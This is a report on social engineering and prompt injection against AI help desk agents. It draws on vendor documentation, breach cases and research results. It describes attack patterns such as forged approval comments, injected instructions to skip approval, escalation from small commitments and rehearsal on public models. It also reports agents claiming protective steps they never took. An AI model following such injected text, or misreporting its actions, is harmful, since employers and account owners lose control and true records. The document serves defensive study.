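# Social engineering of AI agents in IT help desks and ticketing systems

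## How an AI help desk agent works and where its authority comes from

Staff turn to their organisation's IT help desk when a password fails, a laptop breaks or they need new software. The desk records each request in a ticket, which contains the requester's name, a description of the problem, later comments, a status and any approvals. Staff make many requests through a service catalogue, which lists what they may ask for and sets out the form, approvers and steps for each item. People used to do nearly all of this work, but companies now give part of it to help desk agents, which are AI systems that read support requests and can act on them through tools.

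An AI help desk agent is built around a language model, which takes in text (the ticket, help articles, records of similar problems) and produces text. Some of that output consists of tool calls, which are structured instructions to ordinary software, for example to send a reset link or add a named person to a named group. The software carries out each call with the rights of some account. The model has no rights of its own, so the agent's power comes from that account, but how the agent uses it depends on what the model has read. An attacker who cannot get into the account may still be able to write in the ticket, which the model reads. In *Aegis*, a study of attacks on AI voice agents, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) list resetting passwords, recovering accounts and granting access among the jobs of an IT support agent, and they expect those privileges to attract intruders.

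### A password reset

Suppose an employee returns from leave, finds that the old password no longer works, and opens the help desk's chat window. No manager has to approve anything, because the employee is already entitled to the account. The desk only has to confirm that the person in the chat is that employee, which is called authentication. This is awkward because the employee has lost the ordinary proof of identity. Restoring access in this situation is called account recovery.

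ServiceNow is one of the largest sellers of ticketing software. Its *Password Reset for Virtual Agent* describes a chat assistant that resets passwords and unlocks accounts, even for people who have not logged in. The employee types a word such as "reset", and the assistant, according to ServiceNow, sends verification challenges that each customer company configures. After a correct response, it asks for a new password and checks it against the company's rules. The security of the reset depends on the challenges. A code sent to a phone the employee registered long ago is decent evidence of identity, much stronger than a date of birth, which other people know.

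The sequence is different by telephone. In ServiceNow's *Password reset AI voice agent*, updated in August 2026, the agent asks which application the caller needs, looks it up, resolves any ambiguity, and asks how the caller wants to receive the reset link. It then sends the link by email or text message or reads it aloud. None of these steps verifies the caller's identity. A check may come earlier, since the configuration restricts the agent to sessions with an internal role, or later, on the page the link opens. The delivery route still matters because an impostor would hear a link read aloud, whereas a link sent to the address on file would go to the account owner.

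When a user is locked out, the tool has to reset the password with the permissions of the help desk software's own account, because the user has no session it could use. That account can normally reset a great many passwords.

### Access to the finance system

Suppose an analyst who has joined a budgeting project emails the help desk to ask for access to the company's finance system. ServiceNow's *Inbound email action processing* explains that, to turn the email into a ticket, the platform looks for an active user whose address matches the sender's and enters that user as the caller. The platform then acts as that user while it processes the email, which ServiceNow's *User impersonations and inbound actions* describes as impersonating the sender. If the analyst had used the help desk's web portal, the name on the ticket would have come from a login instead of an email address. Even with a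 login, the requester and the person who writes the ticket can be different people. Atlassian's *Overview of permissions in team-managed service projects*, which covers the rival product Jira Service Management, includes advice for clerks who raise a request on someone else's behalf.

ServiceNow's agent for first-line support, the L1 IT Service Desk AI specialist, could take the ticket from there. As ServiceNow describes it, the agent sorts the ticket, searches help articles, past incidents and the catalogue, and asks the requester for more detail if needed. It then scores its proposed answer and goes ahead if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it keeps researching or hands the ticket to a clerk with a history of what it tried. If the ticket requests a catalogue item, such as access to software, the agent can submit the catalogue request itself. The score measures how well the answer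 fits the problem, not whether the requester is entitled to it, so a fraudulent request that closely matches a catalogue item could score very well.

Entitlement is a question of authorization, or whether a person may have a particular action done. The desk may be certain who the analyst is and still have no grounds to open the finance system to them, so the catalogue item sends the request to an approver, perhaps the analyst's manager or the head of finance. Atlassian's *Setting up approvals*, for the version of Jira Service Management that companies run on their own servers, gives two ways to choose the approver. The requester can enter the approver's name or email address, or the company can set a fixed list of approvers and hide the field. Atlassian's examples use the open field for office equipment and the fixed list for software. Atlassian's *What are approvals?* explains that approvers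 in the cloud version can decide in the help centre, straight from an email, or in Slack or Microsoft Teams.

Whether a ticket must wait for its approver depends on configuration. If the only ways out of the approval step are approve and decline, a clerk cannot move the ticket until the approver acts, but can change who the approver is. If an administrator has added a third way out, a clerk can use it without waiting for the approver, and Atlassian states that the step "is not enforced". Companies can also write rules that approve some requests automatically, such as those for hardware below $20.

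Once a request is approved, an automated action can make the change. Many companies manage staff logins through a service such as Okta, and Atlassian's *Okta user lifecycle management now available in Automation* announces a ready-made action that adds a user to a group. If the finance system admits everyone in a certain group, that action alone gives the user access. It needs a user and a group, and it still works if the approval is false.

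### Whose rights the tool uses

The ticket exists because the analyst could not have made that change alone. Fulfilling a request for access always requires somebody else's rights, and the products differ in how they supply those rights.

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* corrects a common misunderstanding by explaining that an access list determines who may call an agent but does not limit what the agent does afterwards. Those limits come from the identity under which the agent runs. By default this is the "dynamic user", meaning whoever called the agent. An administrator can narrow the agent's access by "role masking", which leaves it only the caller's roles that are also on the agent's permitted list. The alternative is an "AI user", the agent's own account with fixed roles, to which masking does not apply. ServiceNow's *Implement access control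 in Now Assist AI agents* gives this option for cases where the agent needs more rights than the caller has, and notes that the run will then succeed even for a caller with lower privileges.

Atlassian's automation rules work similarly to the AI user. In *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an undated entry in Atlassian's public issue tracker, a customer reported that an agent had posted links on a ticket to restricted pages that the person who triggered it had no permission to view. The links did not open for that person. Atlassian replied that the agent's behavior was intended because automations have to run when no user is present, so the agent uses the permissions of the account that connects the rule. The company planned separate accounts for agents.

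### What each part of a ticket proves

Both requests reach the model largely as text, and the parts of that text have very different standing.

| Field | Who can write it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The portal, from a login; the mail software, from the sender's address; a clerk acting for someone | After a login, that someone used that person's account. From an email match alone, that the message carried that address |
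| Description | Whoever opens the ticket | That someone made this request in these words |
| Comments | The requester, clerks, people in copy, AI agents, and in some systems strangers who reply to a forwarded email | At most who posted the comment, and never that its content is true |
| Attachments | Usually anyone who can open or answer the ticket | That a file arrived. A screenshot of an approval is only a picture |
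| Approval state | The workflow software, after an approver's decision or under an automatic rule | That the approver's account, or the rule, accepted this request. It is worth little if the requester chose the approver and nobody checked the choice |
| Linked chat messages | Anyone in the chat | That an account posted the message. An informal "fine by me" approves nothing unless software ties it to the ticket |

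Most text on a ticket is a claim, and only a few fields record a decision. Even the requester's name can be a claim. Zendesk, another seller of support software, warns of a social engineering risk when a company accepts tickets from people who have not logged in, because it is relatively easy to pose as someone else by typing in that person's email address. A Zendesk spokeswoman told Krebs on Security (2025) that anonymous requests can carry any address the submitter chooses, though Zendesk recommends that customers accept tickets only from verified users. Zendesk marks doubtful comments with a warning icon that a clerk can see on the screen, but the warning doesn't reach a model that receives only the comment's text unless someone has arranged to pass it along.

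AI-written summaries can further obscure who made a claim. In an example ServiceNow advertises, a ticket's description contains only a complaint about SharePoint and the word "Urgent", and the AI fills in the rest from the chat. This saves a clerk time, but if the chat contained a false claim that a manager had agreed, the summary could repeat it in the platform's neutral prose without the name of the person who made it.

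### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate power that someone leads into using it for a person who lacks that power. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates a user's code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

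Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users might have had good reason to write in that directory. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. Users could then give the compiler only permissions they already had.

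A help desk agent is in much the same position. The ticket names the account to change, and the model changes it using the permissions of the agent's service account. ServiceNow has fixed a fault of this kind in its Catalog Agent, which used to run its submission tools with every role of the session that called it. A privileged user, or a prompt injection, could therefore submit catalogue requests at that level of privilege. The agent now runs with only two roles. This limits what the agent can do, but it does not help the agent tell whether a request within those limits is genuine. The closest help desk equivalent to Hardy's capability would be a stored approval record that can be checked to see who approved which action, for whom and until when.

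### Social engineering and prompt injection

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person or an AI agent into misusing their access. For example, a caller might pose as a travelling director and demand a new password before a board meeting. The false identity and story are called the pretext. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as material to work on but that someone wrote to steer it. An attacker might, for example, put an instruction to skip the approval step in an attached document. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document or other record outside the attacker's own conversation with the model.

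Prompt injection and social engineering exploit different weaknesses. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel and can confuse the two. Social engineering needs no injected instruction, so it can work even against an agent that obeys its operator perfectly and ignores every command it finds in a ticket. If the agent's rules tell it to grant access once the manager has agreed, and a comment falsely reports that the manager has, the agent will grant access in full compliance with its rules.

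Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, applies the idea of social engineering to AI recipients. A sender, which may be a person, a script or another agent, deliberately uses misleading communication to exploit an agent's responses to social cues, such as authority or obligation, and draw it away from its authorized objectives. Boots also distinguishes who is speaking, what evidence supports the statement, and whether the action is permitted, which often appear together in one friendly message. A sender can deceive an agent solely by treating one of these as proof of another. For example, a service may identify itself truthfully and then falsely claim that its registration entitles it to approve a publication.

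One message can combine both kinds of attack. Boots gives the example of one agent sending another a report with a false claim that the user approved a step, followed by an order to carry it out. On a help desk, a ticket comment could contain a false claim that a manager consented and an order to close the ticket. A filter that looks for commands might remove the order but leave the false claim, which could be enough to get the agent to close the ticket.

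### What vendors sell and what customers have switched on

In late 2026 the main vendors sell agents that take actions as well as answer questions. ServiceNow promises that its first-line specialist will fully resolve routine issues, either on "autopilot" or as a "copilot" whose resolutions a person approves first. Customers can also require human approval for individual sensitive tools. In October 2026 the company added AI Passport. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes it as a signed credential that sets out an agent's identity, permitted actions and accountable owner. In a demonstration, an agent with a $25 refund limit paid an $18 refund, but the controls blocked a $40 one. The credential identifies the agent but not the person who wrote the ticket.

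Atlassian's counterpart is Request Resolver, formerly Rovo Service, which reads a request, draws up a plan and carries it out through connected tools. Atlassian's *Get started with Request Resolver* suggests starting with common access requests and password resets. Every request type begins in a supervised mode, where a team member reviews the plan before the agent acts on it. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* recommends the autonomous mode for access to apps and groups, where sensitive data is unlikely and the plan rarely varies. Access to a finance system would not fit this recommendation because it would involve sensitive data. In either mode, the agent pauses when it has low confidence in a step, and Atlassian's examples are mostly irreversible actions such as deleting files or sending external emails. Adding someone to a group is easy to undo, so it may not trigger the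 pause, even though removing that person later would not recover any data they had copied.

These documents show what the products can do and how they are set up by default. They are poor evidence of how many companies have let an agent reset passwords or grant access without a clerk, and the supervised defaults are a reason not to assume that most have. Microsoft uses its own Employee Self-Service agent as the "front door" for its staff's support questions, and reports a 36 per cent rise in the rate at which employees with access to it solved IT problems themselves. The agent connects to ServiceNow and to personnel systems, but the uses Microsoft describes are mainly finding answers and creating or checking tickets, which require much less authority than changing a password. Incidents such as the Instagram takeovers are firmer evidence that companies have let AI handle account recovery.

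## What attacks on human help desks have shown

Criminals were talking help desk staff into resetting passwords well before companies gave that job to AI systems. Scattered Spider, a group that steals data from large companies to extort money, has made the method notorious. The main official description of how the group works is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The two revised it in July 2025 together with British, Canadian and Australian agencies.

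### The usual attack

The group begins an attack by looking for an employee whose account has wide access. It works out that person's role from business websites and collects personal details from social media, commercial databases and earlier leaks. According to the FBI and CISA, the attackers first call to learn what steps a help desk requires for a password reset, then call staff and help desks again to collect the information needed for those steps for the chosen employee. Each call may look harmless, since explaining the reset procedure does not give anyone access. But when the attacker calls to request the reset, they may already know the questions and have the answers ready.

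In that call the attacker poses as the employee and gives a false reason for being locked out. A new password is often not enough, because many companies also use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or a prompt on the employee's phone. So the attacker also asks the clerk to reset the second factor or move it to a device the attacker controls. The group has also bypassed the second factor without involving the help desk. It has used similar deception to persuade mobile carriers to transfer an employee's phone number, and it has sent employees repeated login prompts until they accepted one. Sometimes it calls employees while posing as the help desk.

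Once logged in, the attacker registers their own second factor. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes callers who posed as employees, obtained a password reset, and then enrolled their own authenticator on the account. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, so a single reset can expose far more than one mailbox.

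From there the attackers move through the company's systems, searching for stored passwords, backups and instructions for remote access, and copying data in bulk. They read email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed them, and the FBI and CISA report that they frequently join the calls where staff plan their response to the intrusion. They also use internal messaging, now from a real account, to trick other employees into giving them more access. In some cases they finish by encrypting the company's servers and demanding a ransom.

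### Clorox: the questions nobody asked

The most detailed public account of such calls comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, filed in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023. It sued Cognizant, the IT services company that had run its help desk for more than a decade. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says the help desk's clerks (the human "agents" of the title) had to follow. The clerk was to send anyone who wanted a new password to MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying staff and letting them reset passwords themselves. If MyID was unavailable, the clerk had to ask for the name of the caller's manager and the caller's MyID username. After any reset, the clerk had to email both the employee and the manager.

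The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* recounts the calls as Clorox describes them. On August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for that employee's Okta account. The clerk asked the caller to connect to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives protected access to its systems from outside. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller said, according to the transcript, and the clerk offered to provide one. Connecting would have required a working login, so the clerk's request might have exposed the impostor by accident, but the clerk treated the missing password as another fault to fix and reset both passwords.

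The caller then reported that the Microsoft second factor was not working, and the clerk reset that as well. Later the same day, the caller had both the second factor and the Okta login reset again, and finally had the clerk change the phone number that received the employee's login codes by text message. That last change was especially useful to the attacker, because any later verification text sent to the number on file would have gone to the attacker's phone.

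Clorox says that no clerk ever verified the caller's identity or sent the emails that should have followed a reset. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the complaint contains three partial transcripts, in which staff comply without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name. It also seems that no one considered the requests together. The caller asked for resets of two passwords and a second factor on the same day, some of them twice, which suggests an impostor.

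The attacker used the first account to learn about the company and then picked a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker got that employee's second factors reset, and the account gave the attacker privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. By then it had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest from lost business. It has also reported recovering $100 million from insurance.

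Cognizant disputes the blame. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, which it called "inept". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead. The events on the calls remain allegations, because the ruling decided only which claims may proceed. Recordings are better evidence than anyone's memory, but Clorox chose the extracts in its complaint, and large parts of the public version are redacted.

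### Co-op and Marks and Spencer: attackers who knew the answers

The caller might well have supplied the manager's name and the username if the clerk had asked for them. Something similar happened in Britain in April 2025, when attackers broke into two large retailers, Co-op and Marks and Spencer (M&S), within about a week of each other. Executives from both companies gave evidence to Parliament on the same day that July.

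In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital and information officer, agreed that someone had called and pretended to be a member of staff in order to change a password. The attackers impersonated a colleague, "successfully answer[ed] a number of security questions", and so got the account reset. Nothing in Elsey's account suggests that anyone broke a rule.

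About an hour after the reset, the attackers began to misuse the account, and Co-op's monitoring raised an alarm within minutes. Staff spent the next day or so locking accounts and trying to restrict what the intruders could do. This quick response greatly limited the damage and stopped the attackers from deploying the ransomware, but Co-op still had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment and run parts of its food business on manual processes for roughly two weeks. It also didn't prevent the theft of personal data that followed the failed identity check. Sharecast News' *Data on all 6.5m Co-op members stolen in attack* (2025) reports that the attackers took the names, addresses and contact details of every Co-op member, but no financial data.

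The M&S case is less clear. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in on 17 April by "sophisticated impersonation". He said they posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than just asking for a new password. A third party was also involved. Norman did not say whether this was a help desk contractor, what the attackers asked for, or what check they had to pass. His description would fit an attacker who passed a check or one who gave convincing details to a clerk who had not asked for any.

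M&S noticed the intrusion two days later. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other savings, compared with a profit of £870 million the year before. A third of its clothing and home sales were online, and each week without online sales cost about £10 million in profit. M&S had shut down many of its own systems as a defence, and its corporate affairs director said that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

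The Clorox and Co-op help desks failed in different ways. At Clorox, if the complaint is accurate, the clerks did not apply the rule they had. Better supervision might have prevented that, or software that refuses to reset a password until the check is complete. At Co-op the desk applied its rule, but the rule was too weak, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. An AI help desk agent that always asked its security questions would do better than the Clorox clerks, but it would still have let in the Co-op attackers.

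### MGM Resorts: a large loss with an unclear beginning

The September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the casino and hotel company, is probably the most famous of these cases. People often retell it as the story of one phone call to a help desk, but the loss is better documented than the call. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) dates the theft of customers' personal information to September 11 and lists dates of birth and driver's licence numbers among the data taken. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by $100 million, according to *MGM Resort’s devastating computer hacking that shut down many casino and hotel* (Palmeri, 2023).

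S&P Global's *What We've Learned About Cybersecurity Risk Following Recent Attacks* (2023) puts that sum at roughly 10 per cent of the company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and rent for the same quarter of 2022. MGM also had less than $10 million in one-time expenses. The attack seriously harmed one quarter's results, but the harm was proportionally much smaller than what M&S expected over its year. Revenue in Las Vegas fell by about $200 million from a year earlier, Hotel Dive reported, although the attack accounts for only part of the weaker results there.

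Hotel Dive described the attackers' way in only as an "alleged social engineering attack". Without a transcript or sworn account of a call, it isn't possible to tell what the caller asked for, or whether a clerk skipped a check or the caller passed one. The MGM attack is good evidence of what an intrusion can cost a company that depends on its computers, but it doesn't establish much about how clerks behave.

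### Missing cases and interested witnesses

All these cases became public because the attack succeeded and the damage was too large to hide. Companies rarely disclose failed attempts. A clerk who refuses a suspicious caller leaves at most an internal note, and some callers presumably try again with someone else. The public record would look much the same whether Scattered Spider succeeded on every second call or every hundredth. It therefore gives no success rate for attacks on clerks, so when a laboratory reports an attack success rate for an AI agent, there is no human figure to compare it with.

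Some successful attacks also go unreported. Norman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that many serious attacks never reach Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that M&S had reason to believe two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Norman acknowledged that this was second-hand. Underreporting is easy to believe, since a company that can recover quietly has little to gain from publicity. M&S favoured making such reports compulsory.

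The people who describe these attacks also have reasons to describe them in a certain way. Clorox, which wants damages from its contractor, says the caller used no elaborate ploy and simply asked. M&S and Co-op, whose executives were answering for their companies' defences, both called the attacks sophisticated. All these descriptions may be accurate, but "sophisticated" can mean little more than that the caller had done some research, which the FBI and CISA treat as a normal part of the method.

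The losses are a poor measure of how badly a help desk performed. They depend on what the stolen account could reach, how soon someone noticed, how well the company had separated its systems and which ones it chose to switch off. Co-op's payment systems and online shops were on separate parts of its network and kept running, while M&S lost its online business for weeks. Cognizant's defence relies partly on this point, since a company with stronger internal barriers might have suffered less harm from the same resets.

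### The checks that the authorities recommend

The FBI and CISA often mention help desks, but their recommendations contain little about them. They advise companies to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, such as methods built on the FIDO standard, which defeat both repeated prompts and phone number hijacking. They also want companies to control which remote access programs can run, divide up their networks, keep offline backups, watch for risky logins and train staff to recognise fraudulent calls. They don't recommend a procedure for clerks to verify a caller's identity. This gap matters because even the strongest second factor gives little protection if a clerk will replace it for anyone who claims to have lost it.

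Google Cloud gives more specific advice for defending against another extortion group, ShinyHunters. At times of heightened risk, it tells help desks to temporarily require a live video call in which the employee shows a government identity document next to their face, and to confirm that the name matches the company's records. The clerk should then get approval from the employee's known manager through a separate channel before making the change. Google tells clerks to reject any request backed only by an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, because ShinyHunters already has such data from earlier breaches.

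Clorox's fallback check consisted of the manager's name and a username. The FBI and CISA list usernames among the things Scattered Spider collects in advance, so the check would probably have been too weak even if the clerk had carried it out. The emails that were supposed to follow each reset might have helped more, particularly the one to the manager, since the attacker might already have been reading the employee's mail.

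## Which parts of the human attack carry over to AI agents

A caller trying to deceive a help desk clerk can claim a high rank, invent a deadline, be friendly, quote details that only an insider should know, or hang up and try another clerk. There is still little direct evidence of how well each tactic would work on an AI help desk agent. The human cases give no success rate for comparison, and most experiments on models use settings unlike a help desk. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models reproduce some regularities of human behaviour and not others, so researchers have to test each one rather than infer it from human psychology.

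### Claimed rank

A clerk may fear a complaint for refusing a director, but a model has no job to lose, so much of the force of rank should disappear. Rank should still work on a model, mainly as false evidence of permission. Training makes models helpful and inclined to follow whoever is entitled to instruct them, and a job title in a message suggests who that is. A company can promise its clerks that nobody will punish them for refusing a director, but that would do little for an agent, which needs a way to check whether the director is really the person writing.

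Boots tested claims of authority on one small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured no effect. In the first test, the model never marked an unsupported fact as verified, whether or not the sender claimed an official role. The claim could have raised that rate and didn't, but 60 matched pairs of cases are too few to show that the model is immune. In the second test, the model requested an unapproved action every time, even without the claim, so the claim couldn't raise the rate and the lack of effect isn't reassuring.

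### Urgency

Deadlines work on clerks partly because clerks are short of time, with other callers waiting. An agent can hold many conversations at once, and one more lookup takes seconds, so urgency should work less well on it. But if the agent weighs the harm of delay against the risk of fraud, an invented emergency still makes it more likely to grant the request, as it would a conscientious clerk. The danger is greatest where the company has an emergency route with fewer checks, because the attacker then only has to get the ticket classed as an emergency.

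*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated attackers against personal AI agents that handle a user's money and data. The attackers combined urgency with claimed authority, emotional appeals and impersonation, and could switch tactics after a refusal. This is realistic, but the results therefore don't show how much urgency alone contributes.

### Rapport and small steps

An attacker might spend a week befriending a clerk, but this would not work on an agent that starts every chat afresh, unless the company has given it a memory of past conversations. Within a single conversation, everything already written influences what the model writes next, so an attacker can get it to agree to something small and then present a larger request as a continuation.

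Commitment, an appeal to consistency with an earlier step, is the persuasion technique with the best experimental support. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites experiments in which seven classic principles of persuasion raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent on average, and commitment had the strongest effect. In Boots's tests, the model first agreed to a limited task. When the sender later cited that agreement as a reason to go further, unauthorized requests rose from 43.3 to 96.7 per cent, although the model's permissions had not changed. The result comes from a single small model, and the reminder of the agreement may have worked only because it made the request sound more relevant.

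He and colleagues saw a similar pattern with money, where attackers began with a trivial payment and moved on to large ones. The agents that fell for this judged each request separately instead of adding up the risk. The Clorox calls, as the company describes them, also went step by step through passwords, second factors and a phone number. An agent could easily repeat the clerks' mistake, but software that counts sensitive changes to one account would detect the pattern.

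### Inside knowledge

Stolen personal details should work as well on an agent as on a clerk if the check consists of fixed questions, as it did at Co-op. An agent has the advantage that it can quickly compare a caller's whole story with the company's records and notice a contradiction. But it could also mistake ten correct details from the same leak for ten separate proofs of identity.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the attacker knows little at the two easier levels, and the agent can call relatives who truthfully deny the story. At the third level, the attacker has rich personal information and the agent can no longer reach anyone to check. Attacks succeed much more often from that level on. He and colleagues attribute the jump to the loss of the checking channels, but the design cannot separate this from the effect of the attacker's greater knowledge, because both change at the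 same level. A help desk that relies on security questions alone has both weaknesses, since an attacker may know the answers and the agent has no other way to check.

### Calling again

Trying again after a refusal can work against both human clerks and AI agents. A caller refused by a strict clerk can hang up and hope to reach a more lenient one. An agent's output varies between attempts because most systems choose words partly at random, and slight changes in how a request is worded can turn a refusal into an approval. The agent also has no record of a caller's earlier attempts, or of a colleague's warning about a strange caller, unless software supplies it.

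Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 5 tries and 64 per cent after 50. Park asks who wins if a model refuses nine times out of ten, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security company Trend Micro. By this formula, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time.

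Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one try, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. Independent tries would have given about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred. The lower observed rates are consistent with some attacks or targets being much more promising than others. In the extreme case, 2 per cent of stories always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who repeats one story fifty times still has only a 2 per cent chance. However, an attacker who improves the story after each refusal raises the chance that the next try will succeed.

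A lockout after five failed attempts limits an attacker with a 2 per cent chance per attempt to about a 10 per cent chance overall. The limit has to apply to the account under attack, because an attacker can easily open a new chat window or use a new email address. The desk also needs to count failures across all accounts, because an attacker who tries once on each of fifty employees has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one account. A lockout should also lead to a stronger check, such as a visit in person. Otherwise anyone could block a real employee's recovery by failing five times in that employee's name.

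### What the attacker gains

Some attacks on AI agents have no real equivalent at a human help desk. A clerk who found an instruction in an attachment to skip the approval step would think it odd and might report it, but a model may follow it. The instruction can also be in text that people don't see. Park points out that a company's network filters don't flag such a ticket because it contains no malicious code. It becomes dangerous only when an agent with tools reads it.

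An attacker can also rehearse in private. Practising on a company's clerks takes time and may alert them, but many of the models behind commercial agents are available to any paying customer. An attacker can try hundreds of stories on the same model and use only the best on the company's help desk. Rehearsal is imperfect because the company's agent has its own instructions, tools and records. But the company doesn't see the attempts that fail in rehearsal, which greatly weakens any defence that depends on detecting failures, such as a lockout.

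The same weakness may also be present in every conversation. Suppose an attacker tells one story to clerks at 1,000 companies, and each clerk independently has a 2 per cent chance of believing it. The attacker can expect about 20 successes and will rarely get more than 35. If all 1,000 companies instead use an identical agent, and 2 per cent of stories always fool it while the rest never do, a story still succeeds at 20 companies on average. But one story in fifty works at all 1,000, and the attacker can find it beforehand by rehearsing. Few real weaknesses would be so uniform, since companies configure their agents differently.

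### What favours the agent

The agent has advantages over a human clerk. It doesn't get tired towards the end of a night shift, lose patience or worry about offending a superior. A vendor that finds a weakness can fix it for every customer at once, whereas companies have to retrain clerks at each help desk separately.

Most importantly, an agent can act only through its tools, so a company can add a tool gateway, which is ordinary code between the model and its tools that can refuse a call. For example, the gateway can block every password reset until the identity system has recorded a successful check. Even if an attacker fools the model, the reset is still blocked. An agent behind this gateway could not skip the check, as Clorox says its clerks did. The same code could restrict clerks too, but they often have other ways into the system, such as an administrator's console.

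An instruction in the agent's prompt cannot replace the gateway. He et al. found agents claiming to have taken protective steps, such as calling the police, without having used any tool to do so. Adding safety instructions made one model, GLM-5, harder to fool, but it also made more of these false claims. The gateway therefore has to look for the check in the identity system's own record and ignore the agent's account.

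### Why reading cannot settle authority

The main argument against letting a model decide who gets access to what has two parts, one based on how language models work and one that would apply to any reader, human or AI.

A model receives the company's rules, the employee's request and a comment about the manager's consent as a single stream of text. Markers label each part as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, but the model has to learn to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which source it attributed a passage to. When they labelled text written in a user's style as tool output, the classifiers still gave it an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text, depending on the model. Declaring that a passage came from the user also raised this probability.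 In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2 per cent for the commands the classifiers rated least like user text and 70 per cent for those they rated most like it. The classifiers were tested on four mid-sized models, and the largest models may distinguish sources better.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection by making the database treat commands and data separately. David C argues that language models offer no such separation because they only predict the next token, and calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". Prompt injection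 may therefore never be fully preventable. David C advises developers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do, and to watch for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

David C also endorses the rule that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. On a help desk, an employee who asks for access to the finance system cannot grant it, so an agent reading the request could not either. The agent could only prepare the request, and separate software would have to make the change after the approver had approved it.

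The other part of the argument concerns false claims, which can deceive even a model that never confuses instructions with data. Probability theory makes the difficulty precise. The odds that a request is genuine, after reading it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(message | genuine requester) / P(message | impostor)

When an attacker can imitate a genuine request well, reading the message hardly changes the odds that it is genuine. The reader has to treat the copy the same way as the real request. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the text doesn't show who sent it.

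OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reaches a similar view from experience with attacks on ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In one example, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting and stated that the assistant was already authorised to process staff records. It worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so ordinary software caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the same position should have and build those. Its agreement with the NCSC carries extra weight because OpenAI sells agents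 and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

### Will better models solve it?

Models have become much harder to attack with injected instructions. The Decoder reports that such attacks failed against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, in all 129 of Anthropic's own browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for its predecessor. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, also sees real progress and describes an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He would still not use such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

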